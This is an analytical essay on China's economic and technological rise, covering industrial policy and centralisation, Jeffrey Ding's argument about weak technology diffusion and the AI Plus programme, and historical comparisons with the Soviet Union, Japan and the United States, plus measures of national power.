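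BYD began by making mobile-phone batteries and then used its experience to make car batteries. Electric cars created a large market for motors, sensors, chips and cooling systems, many of which humanoid robots also need. The commission lists ten Chinese car companies as interested in such robots, and five of them have shown working prototypes. A researcher at China's industry ministry predicts that carmakers could eventually build them for two-thirds of what general robot companies now charge, but the ministry is promoting the industry and may be optimistic.

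Foreign companies built part of this base. Apple placed engineers at more than 1,600 Chinese partners, and some of its suppliers went on to serve Chinese phone makers. Tesla worked with a Chinese machinery company, LK Group, on a press that can cast a car frame in one piece. LK then reportedly shared the technology with other companies in China, including Tesla's new competitor Xiaomi. Beijing encouraged such transfers by making access to its market depend on them. One study that the commission cites found that joint ventures with foreign carmakers raised the quality of the Chinese partners' own cars by up to 12.7% between 2007 and 2014.

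That study is better evidence than a list of shared components, which shows only that one industry could help another. Turning a prototype robot into a product that customers will buy also takes much more work. The flywheels have not been enough in every industry. China has the world's largest manufacturing base but still struggles with jet engines and the most advanced chips.

The argument is much stronger for products that combine many components and improve quickly with mass production. It also complicates the case against duplication, because a battery factory that loses money may train engineers and suppliers who later help a robot company. The factory's profits would not reflect this benefit.

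### State companies and private ones

Beijing leaves many of the fastest-moving industries largely to private companies, which lead in AI, electric vehicles, drones and biotechnology. State-owned enterprises dominate energy, transport, telecommunications and defence. This division suits both kinds of company. State companies can build networks that take years to pay for themselves. China Tower, for example, had 2.8 million 5G base stations by the end of 2024. Private companies can change products quickly and have more reason to make what customers want.

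DiPippo and colleagues cite World Bank research which found that state-owned manufacturers' return on assets was nearly nine percentage points below that of private ones. Part of this gap may exist because the state gives its own companies unprofitable tasks. State-owned companies can still succeed, as the train maker CRRC has.

State firms have better access to credit and public contracts, which can squeeze out private competitors in industries where both operate, such as chips. Private companies also depend on the government's continued tolerance. Even so, the government did not replace Alibaba and Tencent with state firms when it cracked down on them, and both remain among the leading Chinese companies in AI and cloud computing.

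### Does centralisation cure duplication?

Xi has tried to make officials follow Beijing more closely. According to FPRI (2024), the earlier system had too few links between ideas at the top and enforcement at the bottom, and superiors often based promotions on inaccurate information. Xi has since repurposed institutions to supply those links and reduce local discretion.

In the documents that Luo and colleagues studied, top-down policies rose from about 30% of a typical city's policies to 42% after 2013. A new central policy used to reach about ten cities within three years, and now reaches nearly three times as many. Introducing new policies no longer improved officials' chances of promotion, but adopting central ones early did. Luo and colleagues found no sign that inventive officials were more likely to face corruption investigations, though fear of an investigation could still have discouraged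 some of them.

To estimate the cost, Luo and colleagues measured how well each industrial policy suited the city that adopted it. One of their measures compares business investment in the decade before the policy:

*suitability = the industry's share of investment in the city ÷ its share of investment nationwide*

A city's score for an industry is the industry's share of investment in the city divided by its share nationwide. If batteries received 6% of investment in a city and 2% nationwide, the city's score for batteries would be 3. Policies worked better in places with higher scores. A rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary, was associated with 29% more industrial output after the policy began. The same rise in a measure based on local suppliers was associated with only 8% more output. Top-down policies promoted industries that were 18% to 22% less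 suited to the city than those promoted by bottom-up policies.

One estimate is that centralisation costs China about 580 billion yuan of industrial output a year, but also adds 121 billion yuan because officials who no longer compete to invent policies are more willing to copy their rivals. The net loss of about 460 billion yuan would be only about 0.3% of today's GDP, even if all of it counted towards GDP.

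This calculation cannot show whether centralisation reduces duplication. It compares cities, so if a carmaker in one city grows by taking customers from a carmaker elsewhere, the first city's policy looks successful even though the country has gained little. The cost of leaving cities to compete could therefore be higher than the calculation implies. The calculation also leaves out security of supply. Beijing is more likely than local governments to promote industries subject to American export controls, and it may reasonably accept a less suitable location to secure supplies.

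But central direction can also cause duplication. Luo and colleagues find that once Beijing endorses an industry, the cities that adopt it next are much less suited to it than the earlier ones. Wind power began in the north-west, which was windy and had cheap land. After 2013, central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which had weak wind and too few transmission lines, and some of the new wind farms became known as "ghost" farms. Xi's government is telling every province what to build, which is likely to produce more copying. It is also building a unified national market, which is meant to stop provinces from subsidising and protecting their own companies and so could reduce copying.

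DiPippo and colleagues think centralisation has improved compliance at the expense of local experiment, but they are undecided about its overall effect. They say it is too early to know whether the new rules for guidance funds lead to better investments. They also leave open whether Beijing can identify the companies that deserve support and close the others despite local resistance, and whether it can remove waste without losing the competition that made Chinese companies fast and cheap.

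The car industry shows how difficult it would be for officials to pick the successful companies in advance. More than 100 brands sold new-energy vehicles in China in 2024, and the consultancy AlixPartners expects only 15 Chinese electric brands to remain by 2030. To avoid most of the waste, officials would have had to pick those 15 in the early 2010s, when some did not yet exist.

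## How well do new technologies spread through China's economy?

China's carmakers show how quickly the country can build a new industry, but most companies use technology that others make. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) that China's diffusion capacity, its ability to spread new technologies widely through firms and institutions, is far weaker than its capacity to innovate. He concludes that anyone who looks only at innovation will overrate China's long-term prospects.

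### Why wide use matters

Ding focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other inventions more useful. Ding thinks the rise of great powers depends more on how widely they use these technologies, whoever invented them. Many scholars have instead explained it by their command of a few leading industries, such as textiles or chemicals.

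Suppose a new technology raises output by 20% at every company that adopts it. If companies producing a tenth of national output adopt it in the country that invented it, that country's output rises by 2%. A country that starts later but spreads the technology to companies producing half of its output gains 10%. Such gains can take decades, because companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work.

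Someone has to adapt the technology to each factory, hospital or bank, and a few brilliant researchers cannot do this for a whole country. Ding therefore puts most weight on education and training that produce many competent engineers. Companies also need contact with universities, so that the people who develop a technology and the people who sell it can learn from each other.

If this is right, measures of invention can be misleading. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, Ding cites an estimate that more than 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study he cites found that R&D spending and patenting tracked later productivity less well than measures of how actively countries spread information about new products and processes. Ding accepts that invention and adoption often go together,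 since inventors have a head start and practical know-how is hard to pick up from a distance. His argument depends on the gap between the two being unusually large in China.

### How Ding measured the gap

Ding contrasts China's high standing on R&D, papers and patents with its lower standing on measures of adoption. One measure is an index of access to and use of information and communications technology from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. China ranks 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The ranking probably dates from 2017, when the union published its last edition before a gap of several years. The index covers people as well as companies, so it measures adoption in factories only indirectly. Ding adds that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and key industrial software.

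Ding counts a university as able to train ordinary AI engineers if it employs at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. By this measure, China had 29 such universities in 2020–21 and the United States had 159. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding cites regulatory obstacles as well as the shortage of skills.

Counting universities avoids treating every computer science degree as equally good, but it judges teaching by a research credential, gives a university with 50 AI students the same weight as one with 5,000, and misses everyone who learns at work. A gap of more than five to one probably reflected a real American advantage in 2020–21, but it doesn't measure how many capable engineers each country had. China's university count has probably risen since, given how much AI research the country now produces.

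### Robots, cloud services and software

For a while, robots looked like the best evidence against Ding. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, compares countries by robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* put China's density at 470 in 2023, the third highest in the world, compared with 295 for the United States.

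The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) originally published a robot density for China that was almost three times too high. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from the figure and found that IFR must have divided about 1.76 million robots by 37 million workers. That is close to the number of workers in an official series that leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, which gives a density of about 167 robots per 10,000 employees. In 2026 IFR switched to updated Chinese employment data and put China's 2024 density at 166, 22nd in the world. The United States was eighth with 307, and South Korea led with 1,220.

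But China is catching up. Its robot density rose by 17% in 2024, while North America's rose by 4%. If China and the United States continued at those rates, China would overtake the United States around 2030. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, a fifth more than the year before and 59% of the world total. American factories installed nearly 38,500, according to *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (李, 2026).

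Electronics, vehicles, and metal and machinery accounted for 72% of the robots installed in China. The totals are therefore a good guide to automation in phone and car manufacturing, but a much weaker one to automation in the rest of the economy. Foreign suppliers increased their installations in China by 27%, compared with 15% for domestic suppliers. That is a setback for self-reliance but not for diffusion, since a Japanese robot can make a Chinese factory just as productive. A rule that pushed factories towards inferior Chinese robots could improve self-reliance but slow the spread of automation.

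China's low use of shared cloud services, less than half the American share, supports Ding's argument more clearly. A company that rents computing can try new software without buying servers, so low cloud use probably slows the adoption of AI as well. *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (吴, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, describes a more encouraging case, a computing centre in Wuxi that opened in June 2026 with 2,000 Chinese-made processor cards. It was running at full capacity in under three months and has more than 20 customers.

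Industrial software remains a weakness by the industry's own account. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) describes a centre in Jinan where the company Inspur Yunzhou is trying to improve Chinese software for designing products and running factories. Its list of common problems includes poor usability and a weak understanding of industrial work. Foreign suppliers dominate research software, but their dominance does not show how many companies use it.

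### AI Plus

China's government now treats adoption as a priority in its own right, partly because Chinese developers have less compute and capital than American ones, as Kyle Chan (2026), now at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee. Ding says countries should take a similar approach to general-purpose technologies.

The main programme is AI Plus, which the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set out in August. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and intelligent agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent is AI software that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

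The State Council does not say whether the percentages in these targets refer to people, companies or machines. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, connected cars, home appliances and watches. If owning one such device is enough, China could meet the target as people replace their phones, even if no factory changes how it works.

Other parts of the programme match Ding's theory more closely. The State Council calls for teaching AI at every level of education, training workers in new skills, and linking education more closely with industry. It wants standard cloud services that companies can rent, and national pilot bases where developers can test AI for particular industries. It also asks officials to tolerate failed experiments. These measures could do more for productivity than new phones would, but they have no numerical targets.

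A follow-up plan for manufacturing does include numbers. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that officials will select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". These companies might teach others, but officials can also meet the target by choosing 1,000 companies that were already good at using AI, much as earlier officials met patent targets with patents of little novelty.

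### What AI Plus has achieved so far

By late 2026 Chinese official bodies were reporting high rates of AI use, but their figures measured different things.

| Official figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | AI "penetration" in key industries | Late 2026 |
| Over 50% | People who use generative AI | Mid-2026 |
| Over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI | June 2026 |

The first figure comes from the national planning commission, as reported by Xinhua. The others come from the China Internet Network Information Center, as reported in 郑 (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. The gap between 80% of key industries and only about a third of larger manufacturers is hard to explain unless the commission uses a much looser definition of AI adoption. It may count any industry or company with at least one AI application, in which case a steelworks with a single AI inspection camera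 would count as much as one that had reorganised production around AI.

The figure for manufacturers is more useful for testing Ding's argument, but it does not show how intensively they use AI. It also leaves out small firms, which often adopt technology later. An American survey covering businesses of every size would therefore show a lower rate even if similar companies in the two countries adopted AI at the same rate. A survey asking whether companies have ever tried AI will also show a higher rate than one asking whether they used it in the past fortnight. A reliable comparison would require asking similar companies in both countries the same question.

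Individuals in China have taken up generative AI very quickly. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports an estimate of more than 700 million users. According to 郑, 76% of users ask it questions and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. That would be about 230 million people using AI for office tasks, but this is only weak evidence that their employers have become more productive.

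Agents have much further to go. 吴 reports that office agents receive more than 20 million visits a month. Even if every visit came from a different person, those visitors would make up only about 3% of the country's generative AI users. The count leaves out other kinds of agents, but China would probably need a very generous definition to reach 70% by 2027.

China has more than 30 national pilot bases and over 1,000 AI applications across 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine. At a lithium mine in the Kunlun Mountains, a Huawei system operates more than 50 driverless trucks. A turbine factory in Shanghai uses an AI agent to plan how to make its blades. State media chose these examples, so they may not be typical. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told Xinhua that many earlier applications had never got beyond sample projects, and warned against putting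 concepts ahead of practical results.

The output of China's core AI industry was expected to exceed 750 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At that rate, output for the year would pass the national AI plan's 2030 goal of 1 trillion yuan, assuming that officials still define the industry as they did in 2017. But Ding's argument is about how much customers gain from AI companies' products, which output figures don't measure.

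### Criticisms and replies

A fair criticism of Ding's data is that they are old. The university count and the telecommunications ranking both predate the spread of chatbots, so neither can show how Chinese companies have responded to the technology.

China has also adopted some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments, high-speed rail and electric vehicles. Ding regards rail and mobile payments as exceptions to the general trend. The outline of his Sinica Podcast interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, lists China's successes as cases that do not involve general-purpose technologies. That classification is reasonable for electric cars, which mostly replace other cars, but less convincing for mobile payments, which almost any shop can use, or for robots. If Ding's supporters could reclassify every Chinese success this way, no evidence would count against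 the theory.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy*. In it, Daniel Drezner points out that Ding's theory is of limited use unless someone can identify general-purpose technologies in advance. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable early guess, for example by finding all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counting how many technical fields they cover. This may help to establish that AI is a general-purpose technology, but it does not show who is using it well. Victor Seow, a historian, asks in the same collection what counts as successful adoption and who decides. The planning commission's 80% figure is a good example of why that matters, and Ding's reply offers no alternative measure.

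Drezner also doubts that governments can act on a theory about effects that take decades to appear. Ding answers that they can at least use it to see what to avoid. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and would harm the United States by turning away Chinese students who could become AI engineers there. The long delay also makes the theory hard to test, because weak productivity gains from AI in 2026 could precede either success or failure.

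Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring them afterwards from the countries where technology spread. Ding concedes in his reply that the book does not do this. The institutions have changed, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, though their purpose has stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills. If so, Xi's centralisation could hinder AI Plus, even as the programme funds more training.

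Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks China's size gives it an advantage that Japan never had. With four times the US population, China could match the US economy with a quarter of US output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that a large population also requires more spending on welfare and domestic security. Kang's better argument is that China was once very good at diffusion. Ding's own book attributes 78% of the country's growth between 1978 and 2007 to productivity, and much of this was catch-up growth. Ding does not answer this argument, although the slowdown since 2007 suggests that the earlier success may be a poor guide to the present.

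AI may also spread differently from earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. An AI model can write the software that a company needs to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. 吴 describes a third-year student on a placement at a glass company in Guangdong who used off-the-shelf office software and agents to build an automatic ordering system. The company might once have needed a software engineer for this kind of job, though one success story in a Party newspaper is slight evidence.

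If AI can supply much of the skill that companies lack, a shortage of engineers will do less to slow its spread. Companies would instead need more compute to run the AI, and export controls make compute harder for China to obtain. Ding's reply does not address this possibility, which could weaken his case more than any of the new adoption figures.

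## What do the Soviet Union, Japan and other past challengers suggest?

Ding's argument about diffusion draws on history, as do most forecasts of China's long-run power. China is the third country since 1945 that many Americans have expected to overtake the United States, after the Soviet Union and Japan, which both failed to do so. The United States was itself a successful challenger in the late nineteenth century.

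### The Soviet Union

The Soviet economy grew fast enough in the 1950s to alarm its rivals. In the 1961 edition of his widely used economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might pass America's as early as 1984. In the 1980 edition, he moved the earliest date to 2002. Soviet GDP peaked at about 44% of the American level, according to a study of great powers by the Dartmouth political scientist Lind (2024).

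Most Soviet growth came from building more factories, machines and infrastructure. *Inspiration and Perspiration Factors in Economic Growth* (Didenko, Földvári and van Leeuwen, 2013) estimates that Soviet physical capital per person rose almost twentyfold between the 1930s and the 1980s, while output per person rose less than fourfold. Over this period, capital per rouble of yearly output rose from about 0.9 roubles to 4.5.

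Economists disagree about why the returns to Soviet investment faded. A common explanation is that efficiency stopped improving, but William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that total factor productivity grew at a fairly constant rate from 1950 to 1987. In their account, Soviet industry could not easily replace workers with machines, so each extra machine added less output. If the capital stock grows by 8% a year and 1% more capital raises output by 0.5%, investment adds 4 percentage points to annual growth. If, after decades of investment, 1% more capital raises output by only 0.15%, the same 8% growth in capital adds 1.2 points. Japan and South Korea also invested very heavily, but they could replace labour with capital more easily.

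China has also relied on investment. Didenko and colleagues estimate that between the 1980s and the 2000s its physical capital per person grew sixfold and its output per person threefold. But its human capital, which they measure by the cost of education, grew tenfold. They credit China's supply of skilled people, who could run the new machines, with limiting the loss of efficiency. In the Soviet Union, human capital had grown much more slowly than physical capital.

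These data end before most of China's slowdown, and the resemblance has grown since. Hammer and Yusuf's 2020 paper for the US International Trade Commission, *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?*, cites an estimate that China needed 4.2 yuan of investment for each extra yuan of yearly output in 2000 and 8.3 yuan in 2018. An economy that invests 42% of its income would grow by 10% a year at the 2000 rate and by 5% at the 2018 rate.

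Soviet engineers designed capable computers, such as the BESM-6, but the different models could not run one another's programs and factories made few of them. At the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360 so that Soviet users could run IBM's large stock of software. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964 and was already selling its successor when the first Soviet versions appeared in about 1972. A country that waits for a foreign machine before copying it will always be behind, and its own designers lose practice. Still, critics probably blame the decision for too much, because Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, which would have held back a domestic design as well.

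Ding uses the postwar Soviet Union as an example of strong science with weak adoption. Lind notes that it led the world in chemistry, mathematics and physics early in the Cold War. Soviet engineers also helped pioneer continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and saves energy. Yet by the late 1980s Soviet steelworks cast less than a fifth of their steel this way, while Japan's cast more than nine-tenths. A Soviet manager whose bonus depended on monthly tonnage and who faced no competitors had little reason to stop production to install new equipment.

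Most Chinese companies have plenty of competitors, and many sell to foreign customers who can buy from others. The Soviet experience is therefore a poor guide to Chinese carmakers. It may be more relevant to industries in which the state owns both the producer and the main customers, such as airliner manufacturing.

### Japan

Japan's challenge was commercial. In 1976 its trade ministry brought five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) into a four-year project on very-large-scale integration, or fitting far more components onto each chip. The government paid about two-fifths of the cost of roughly 70 billion yen. Engineers from rival companies worked in a joint laboratory on shared problems, such as printing finer patterns and growing better silicon crystals. Each company then designed its own chips. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were selling most of the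 world's memory chips. They might have succeeded without the project, because they were already investing heavily and Japan's telephone monopoly had its own chip programme.

In 1982 the same ministry started the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language within ten years. The machines would use many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. Foreign governments took the plan seriously. DARPA, the American military research agency, began a large computing programme in 1983, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain and the European Community launched their own programmes. The Japanese researchers built working machines, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and AI later advanced by other methods.

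The two projects make a useful comparison because the same ministry ran both within a few years. The chip companies knew what to make, since customers wanted denser memory and would want it denser still two years later. The Fifth Generation planners had to guess which kind of computing would matter in the 1990s. China's successes in high-speed rail and electric cars look more like the chip project, because the general direction was clear. When the direction is unclear, China also has an advantage over 1980s Japan, because its cities and companies often make many separate bets. One ministry's wrong guess need not ruin the whole effort unless everyone has to follow it.

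American alarm about Japan soon spread beyond computers. Katz recalls in *China Caught In "High-Technology/Low-Productivity Trap"* that in 1989 the economist Larry Summers thought Americans might be right to see Japan as a greater threat than the Soviet Union. A book published in 1991 predicted war between the United States and Japan within two decades. Japan's long stagnation began around then. Its companies remained excellent at cars, robots and specialised materials, but the rest of the economy did not keep up.

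Katz, a journalist who has written about Japan's economy for decades, sees the same split in China and borrows Hammer and Yusuf's name for it. Solar equipment, cars and batteries together employ only 2.4% of Chinese workers. Factories employ 18% of workers and produce 25% of GDP, while farms employ 22% and produce 7%, so a factory worker produces more than four times as much as a farm worker. Katz also points to "zombie" companies, which do not earn enough to pay the interest on their debts. According to economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, zombies rose from 4% of Chinese manufacturing companies in 2020 to 11% in 2024, and reached 17% of service companies. Japanese banks kept similar companies alive in the 1990s.

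The zombie firms are better evidence of a Japanese-style problem than the employment shares are. A highly automated industry will always employ few people, and it also benefits its suppliers and customers. The productivity gap between farms and factories is also partly an opportunity, because a farm worker who moves to a more productive job raises national output. Japan had much less of this opportunity left by 1990.

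Katz adds that China rose from 35th to 10th in the Global Innovation Index between 2013 and 2025, but that among the top 20 countries, those ranked higher do not tend to grow faster. This fits Hammer and Yusuf's finding that China spent nearly ten times as much as India on R&D, but its productivity had recently fallen behind India's by one common measure. They warn that such productivity estimates vary widely.

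China has some advantages that Japan lacked, but it is also slowing at an earlier stage of development. It is much poorer than Japan was when Japanese growth stalled, so it should have more room to catch up. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and gave way to American pressure over chip exports in 1986, which Beijing would be much less likely to do. China also has four times America's population, whereas Japan had about half. Katz does not predict lost decades for China, and thinks that even a weak economy can support China's geopolitical challenge to the West.

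### The United States as a challenger

The American economy overtook Britain's in size in the 1870s and in output per person in the early twentieth century, but the United States did not yet lead in science. By 1930 Americans had won four Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, while Germans had won more than 20.

In Ding's account, the United States rose because it spread technology widely. Its new colleges trained large numbers of practical engineers, and its manufacturers applied the same machine tools and standard parts to guns, sewing machines, bicycles and then cars. Electricity also spread widely through American industry, although many of the underlying discoveries were European. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than three-quarters by 1929.

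Britain tried to keep its technology from leaving by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. American manufacturers got around the rules by recruiting British mechanics who knew the designs from memory. Technology is harder to transfer this way when a machine has tens of thousands of parts and depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers.

China resembles this earlier America in its huge home market and its skill at mass production. But Ding's evidence suggests that, unlike the United States then, China is now stronger in research than in adopting technology. China is also much further behind the leading economy. Its output per person was 30% of America's in 2023, whereas America's was already about three-quarters of Britain's in 1870. Much of China's economy still has to reach the technological frontier.

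### Projecting China from its neighbours

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all grew quickly for decades and then slowed. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, use them to project China's path to 2100. Their model has a single production formula, which for China is:

*output = capital^0.5 × (technology × workers)^0.5*

In the model, households decide how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest. In the standard version, a poor country has so little capital that new investment earns returns of about 500% a year, which no real country has had. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that China's technology catches up with America's gradually, so new factories become worth building only as the technology improves.

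The model uses estimates of China's actual productivity up to 2023, then assumes that China will follow the path its neighbours took at a similar stage. It matches the countries by the year in which each reached Japan's 1950 income of about $3,100 per person, at 2021 prices. China reached that level in 1995, so China in 2023 corresponds to Japan in 1978, Taiwan in 1989 and South Korea in 2000. Over the next 23 years, the neighbours' average productivity hardly rose relative to America's. In the model, China's total factor productivity therefore rises only from 44% of the American level to 45% by 2046, and then stays there.

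The main result is that Chinese income per person reaches about 38% of the American level in 2100, not far above today's 30%. The American economy starts to grow faster than China's by 2034, partly because China's population is shrinking.

Two more optimistic runs give very different results. In one, China's productivity moves gradually towards 70% of America's, the average its neighbours reached. In the other, China grows as its neighbours did from the point when their productivity was as far behind America's as China's is now. The last column below multiplies income per person by about 1.5, the ratio of China's population to America's that the United Nations projects for 2100.

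| Assumption | Productivity in 2100 | Income per person in 2100 | Total output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' path, matched by years of growth | 45% of US | 38% of US | About 57% of US |
| Gradual approach to 70% of US productivity | 63% | 72% | About 108% |
| Neighbours' path, matched by productivity | 63% | 75% | About 113% |

Whether China has the larger economy in 2100 therefore depends on how the economists match its catch-up to its neighbours'. Their main version has some support, because China's catch-up has already slowed to its neighbours' pace. But Japan's productivity levelled off at 55% of America's, South Korea's at just under two-thirds and Taiwan's at 81%. The main forecast holds only if China levels off well below all three, which is possible but not supported by the neighbours' history.

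The model tracks China's income since 1978 closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gave it China's measured productivity and chose the base year for that series to get the best fit. The model predicts less investment after 2008 than official statistics show. They attribute the gap partly to low-return projects and partly to faulty data.

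Population is the more certain part of the forecast, at least for the next decade, because nearly everyone who will be working in 2034 is already alive. In the long run, the United Nations expects China's population to shrink by 1.7% a year, even with some recovery in births. For total output to grow by 3% a year, productivity would then have to grow by about 4.7%. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call this a very high bar, though not inconceivable given progress in AI and automation.

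### Catching up and inventing

The model takes productivity as given, so it cannot explain why catch-up stops. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, offers an explanation in his book *How Progress Ends*. According to a review, Asian Century Institute's *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026), Frey thinks centralised economies are good at catch-up growth because they can direct a lot of money and labour towards methods that already work elsewhere. At the frontier, nobody knows what will work, so people close to the technology need the freedom to try ideas that their superiors doubt, and new companies need room to replace old ones.

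Frey applies this to the Soviet Union, which was not ready for the computer age, and to Japan, whose conglomerates missed the shift from hardware to software. He does not think Beijing planned most of China's catch-up, because provinces and counties experimented and competed. He worries that China is centralising just as it needs to invent more. He also sees the United States becoming less dynamic, as established companies lobby for protection and buy promising start-ups to close them.

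The explanation fits the broad pattern, but "centralised" covers very different systems. Soviet ministries ran nearly every factory, while Toyota and Nissan were private companies that competed fiercely. If both systems count as centralised, it is hard to predict which countries should stagnate. China's productivity growth also fell after about 2007, several years before Xi took power. His centralisation therefore cannot have started the slowdown, though it could still make it worse.

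Frey's distinction also matters less for self-reliance than for leadership in AI. Making a chip that a foreign company already makes is a catch-up task, even if the chip is very advanced, because engineers know it can work.

### Measuring national power

An economy can stop catching up in income per person and still be large enough to challenge the leader. Comparisons of national power therefore depend on how much size counts relative to income per person.

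Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, a 2018 article, argues that GDP exaggerates the power of large, poor countries. Their people consume most of what they produce, and the state has to feed, police and protect them before it can spend anything abroad. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, wants to count only the resources left after such costs. Since nobody can measure these directly for two centuries of history, he uses a substitute:

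*power = GDP × GDP per person*

The formula multiplies GDP by GDP per person. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of Beckley's book, GDP represents a country's size, and GDP per person represents how efficiently it uses its resources, including its armed forces. If two countries have the same GDP but one has twice as many people, the more populous country gets half the score.

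Under this measure, adding a small region raises a country's score only if the region's output per person is more than half the national average. A province below that threshold lowers the score, even if it holds vital minerals or a naval base.

Beckley tested the measure on long rivalries and on the outcomes of wars and disputes since the early nineteenth century, and found that it predicted the winners better than GDP or an older index based partly on population and steel. For example, Angus Maddison's estimates make China's economy in 1870 nearly twice the size of Britain's, but Beckley's formula gives Britain about three times China's score, which is much closer to their real military strength. But the two countries' scores were about level in 1850, eight years after Britain won the First Opium War, so the formula would not have predicted that victory, although it was less wrong than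 GDP.

Lind tested the same formula against historians' lists of the great powers from 1820 to 1990, comparing each country with the leading state of its time. GDP and Beckley's measure both separated the great powers from other countries fairly well, but GDP per person did not. The typical great power had only 15% of the leader's score on Beckley's measure, and the middle half of the group ranged from 8% to 28%. The Soviet Union's best figures for GDP (44%) and GDP per person (37%) multiply to about 16%.

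The table applies the measure to the IMF's estimates for 2025, published in October of that year.

| | At market exchange rates | At purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| China's GDP | $19.4 trillion | $41.0 trillion |
| American GDP | $30.6 trillion | $30.6 trillion |
| China's GDP as a share of America's | 63% | 134% |
| China's GDP per person as a share of America's | 15% | 33% |
| China's score on Beckley's measure as a share of America's | About 10% | About 44% |

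China's score is more than four times as high at purchasing power parity as at market exchange rates because the formula multiplies GDP by GDP per person. Switching to parity rates roughly doubles both, and so roughly quadruples the product. Whether China has "10% of American power" or "44%" by this measure therefore depends mostly on the exchange rate used.

Parity rates are better for comparing China with past great powers, because Maddison's historical figures use them too. They also suit soldiers' wages and weapons made in China, while market rates are better for imports, foreign loans and overseas bases. At parity rates, and using slightly different prices, Lind puts China's score for 2023 at 36%, well above the Soviet peak. She estimates China's military spending at 32% of America's, also within the normal range for a great power (23% to 105%).

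Beckley and Lind therefore use the same formula to reach opposite conclusions. Beckley stresses how far China trails the United States. Lind replies that great powers usually trail the leader by a wide margin and can still fight it or compete with it for decades. Her benchmark seems better for judging whether China can sustain a rivalry, and Beckley's for judging whether it will dominate. Lind argues in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025) that China and the United States are now the only great powers.

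### Peak China and its critics

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made the best-known case for Peak China in their book *Danger Zone* (2022). They argue that China grew with the help of a young workforce, cheap resources and welcoming foreign markets, and that it is losing all of these advantages while its debts grow. They warn that a country that has risen quickly and expects to decline may use force while it still can. Their examples include Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States after losing access to American oil. Brands and Beckley expected the danger, especially to Taiwan, to be greatest in the 2020s.

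Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, argue in *Underestimating China* (2025) that scale matters more than the weaknesses Brands and Beckley list. China's factories and shipyards can produce more ships, drones and missiles than the United States can alone, and an ageing population will not soon change that. Their argument implies that China will be a lasting and confident rival rather than a desperate one. They want the United States to pool its markets, industry and military capacity with its allies, which together have a much larger economy than China.

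Both sides of the debate over whether China has peaked relative to America can cite recent GDP figures. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* reports that China's GDP was 71% of America's at market rates in 2020 and that many forecasters expected it to take the lead within two decades. By 2025 the figure was down to 63%. China's economy grew faster than America's in real terms throughout those years, but the ratio fell because American prices rose much more than Chinese ones and the yuan weakened. A lower ratio at market rates reduces what China can buy abroad, but it does not mean its factories produce less.

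The forecast about war is weaker than the forecast about growth. The Soviet Union was stagnating when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but a decade later it gave up its empire in eastern Europe with little fighting. Japan's relative decline after 1991 was peaceful. Much seems to depend on whether leaders believe their position will worsen and what they think they could gain by force. Beijing's public plans run to 2035 and 2049, which suggests patience, although a worried government might publish the same plans.

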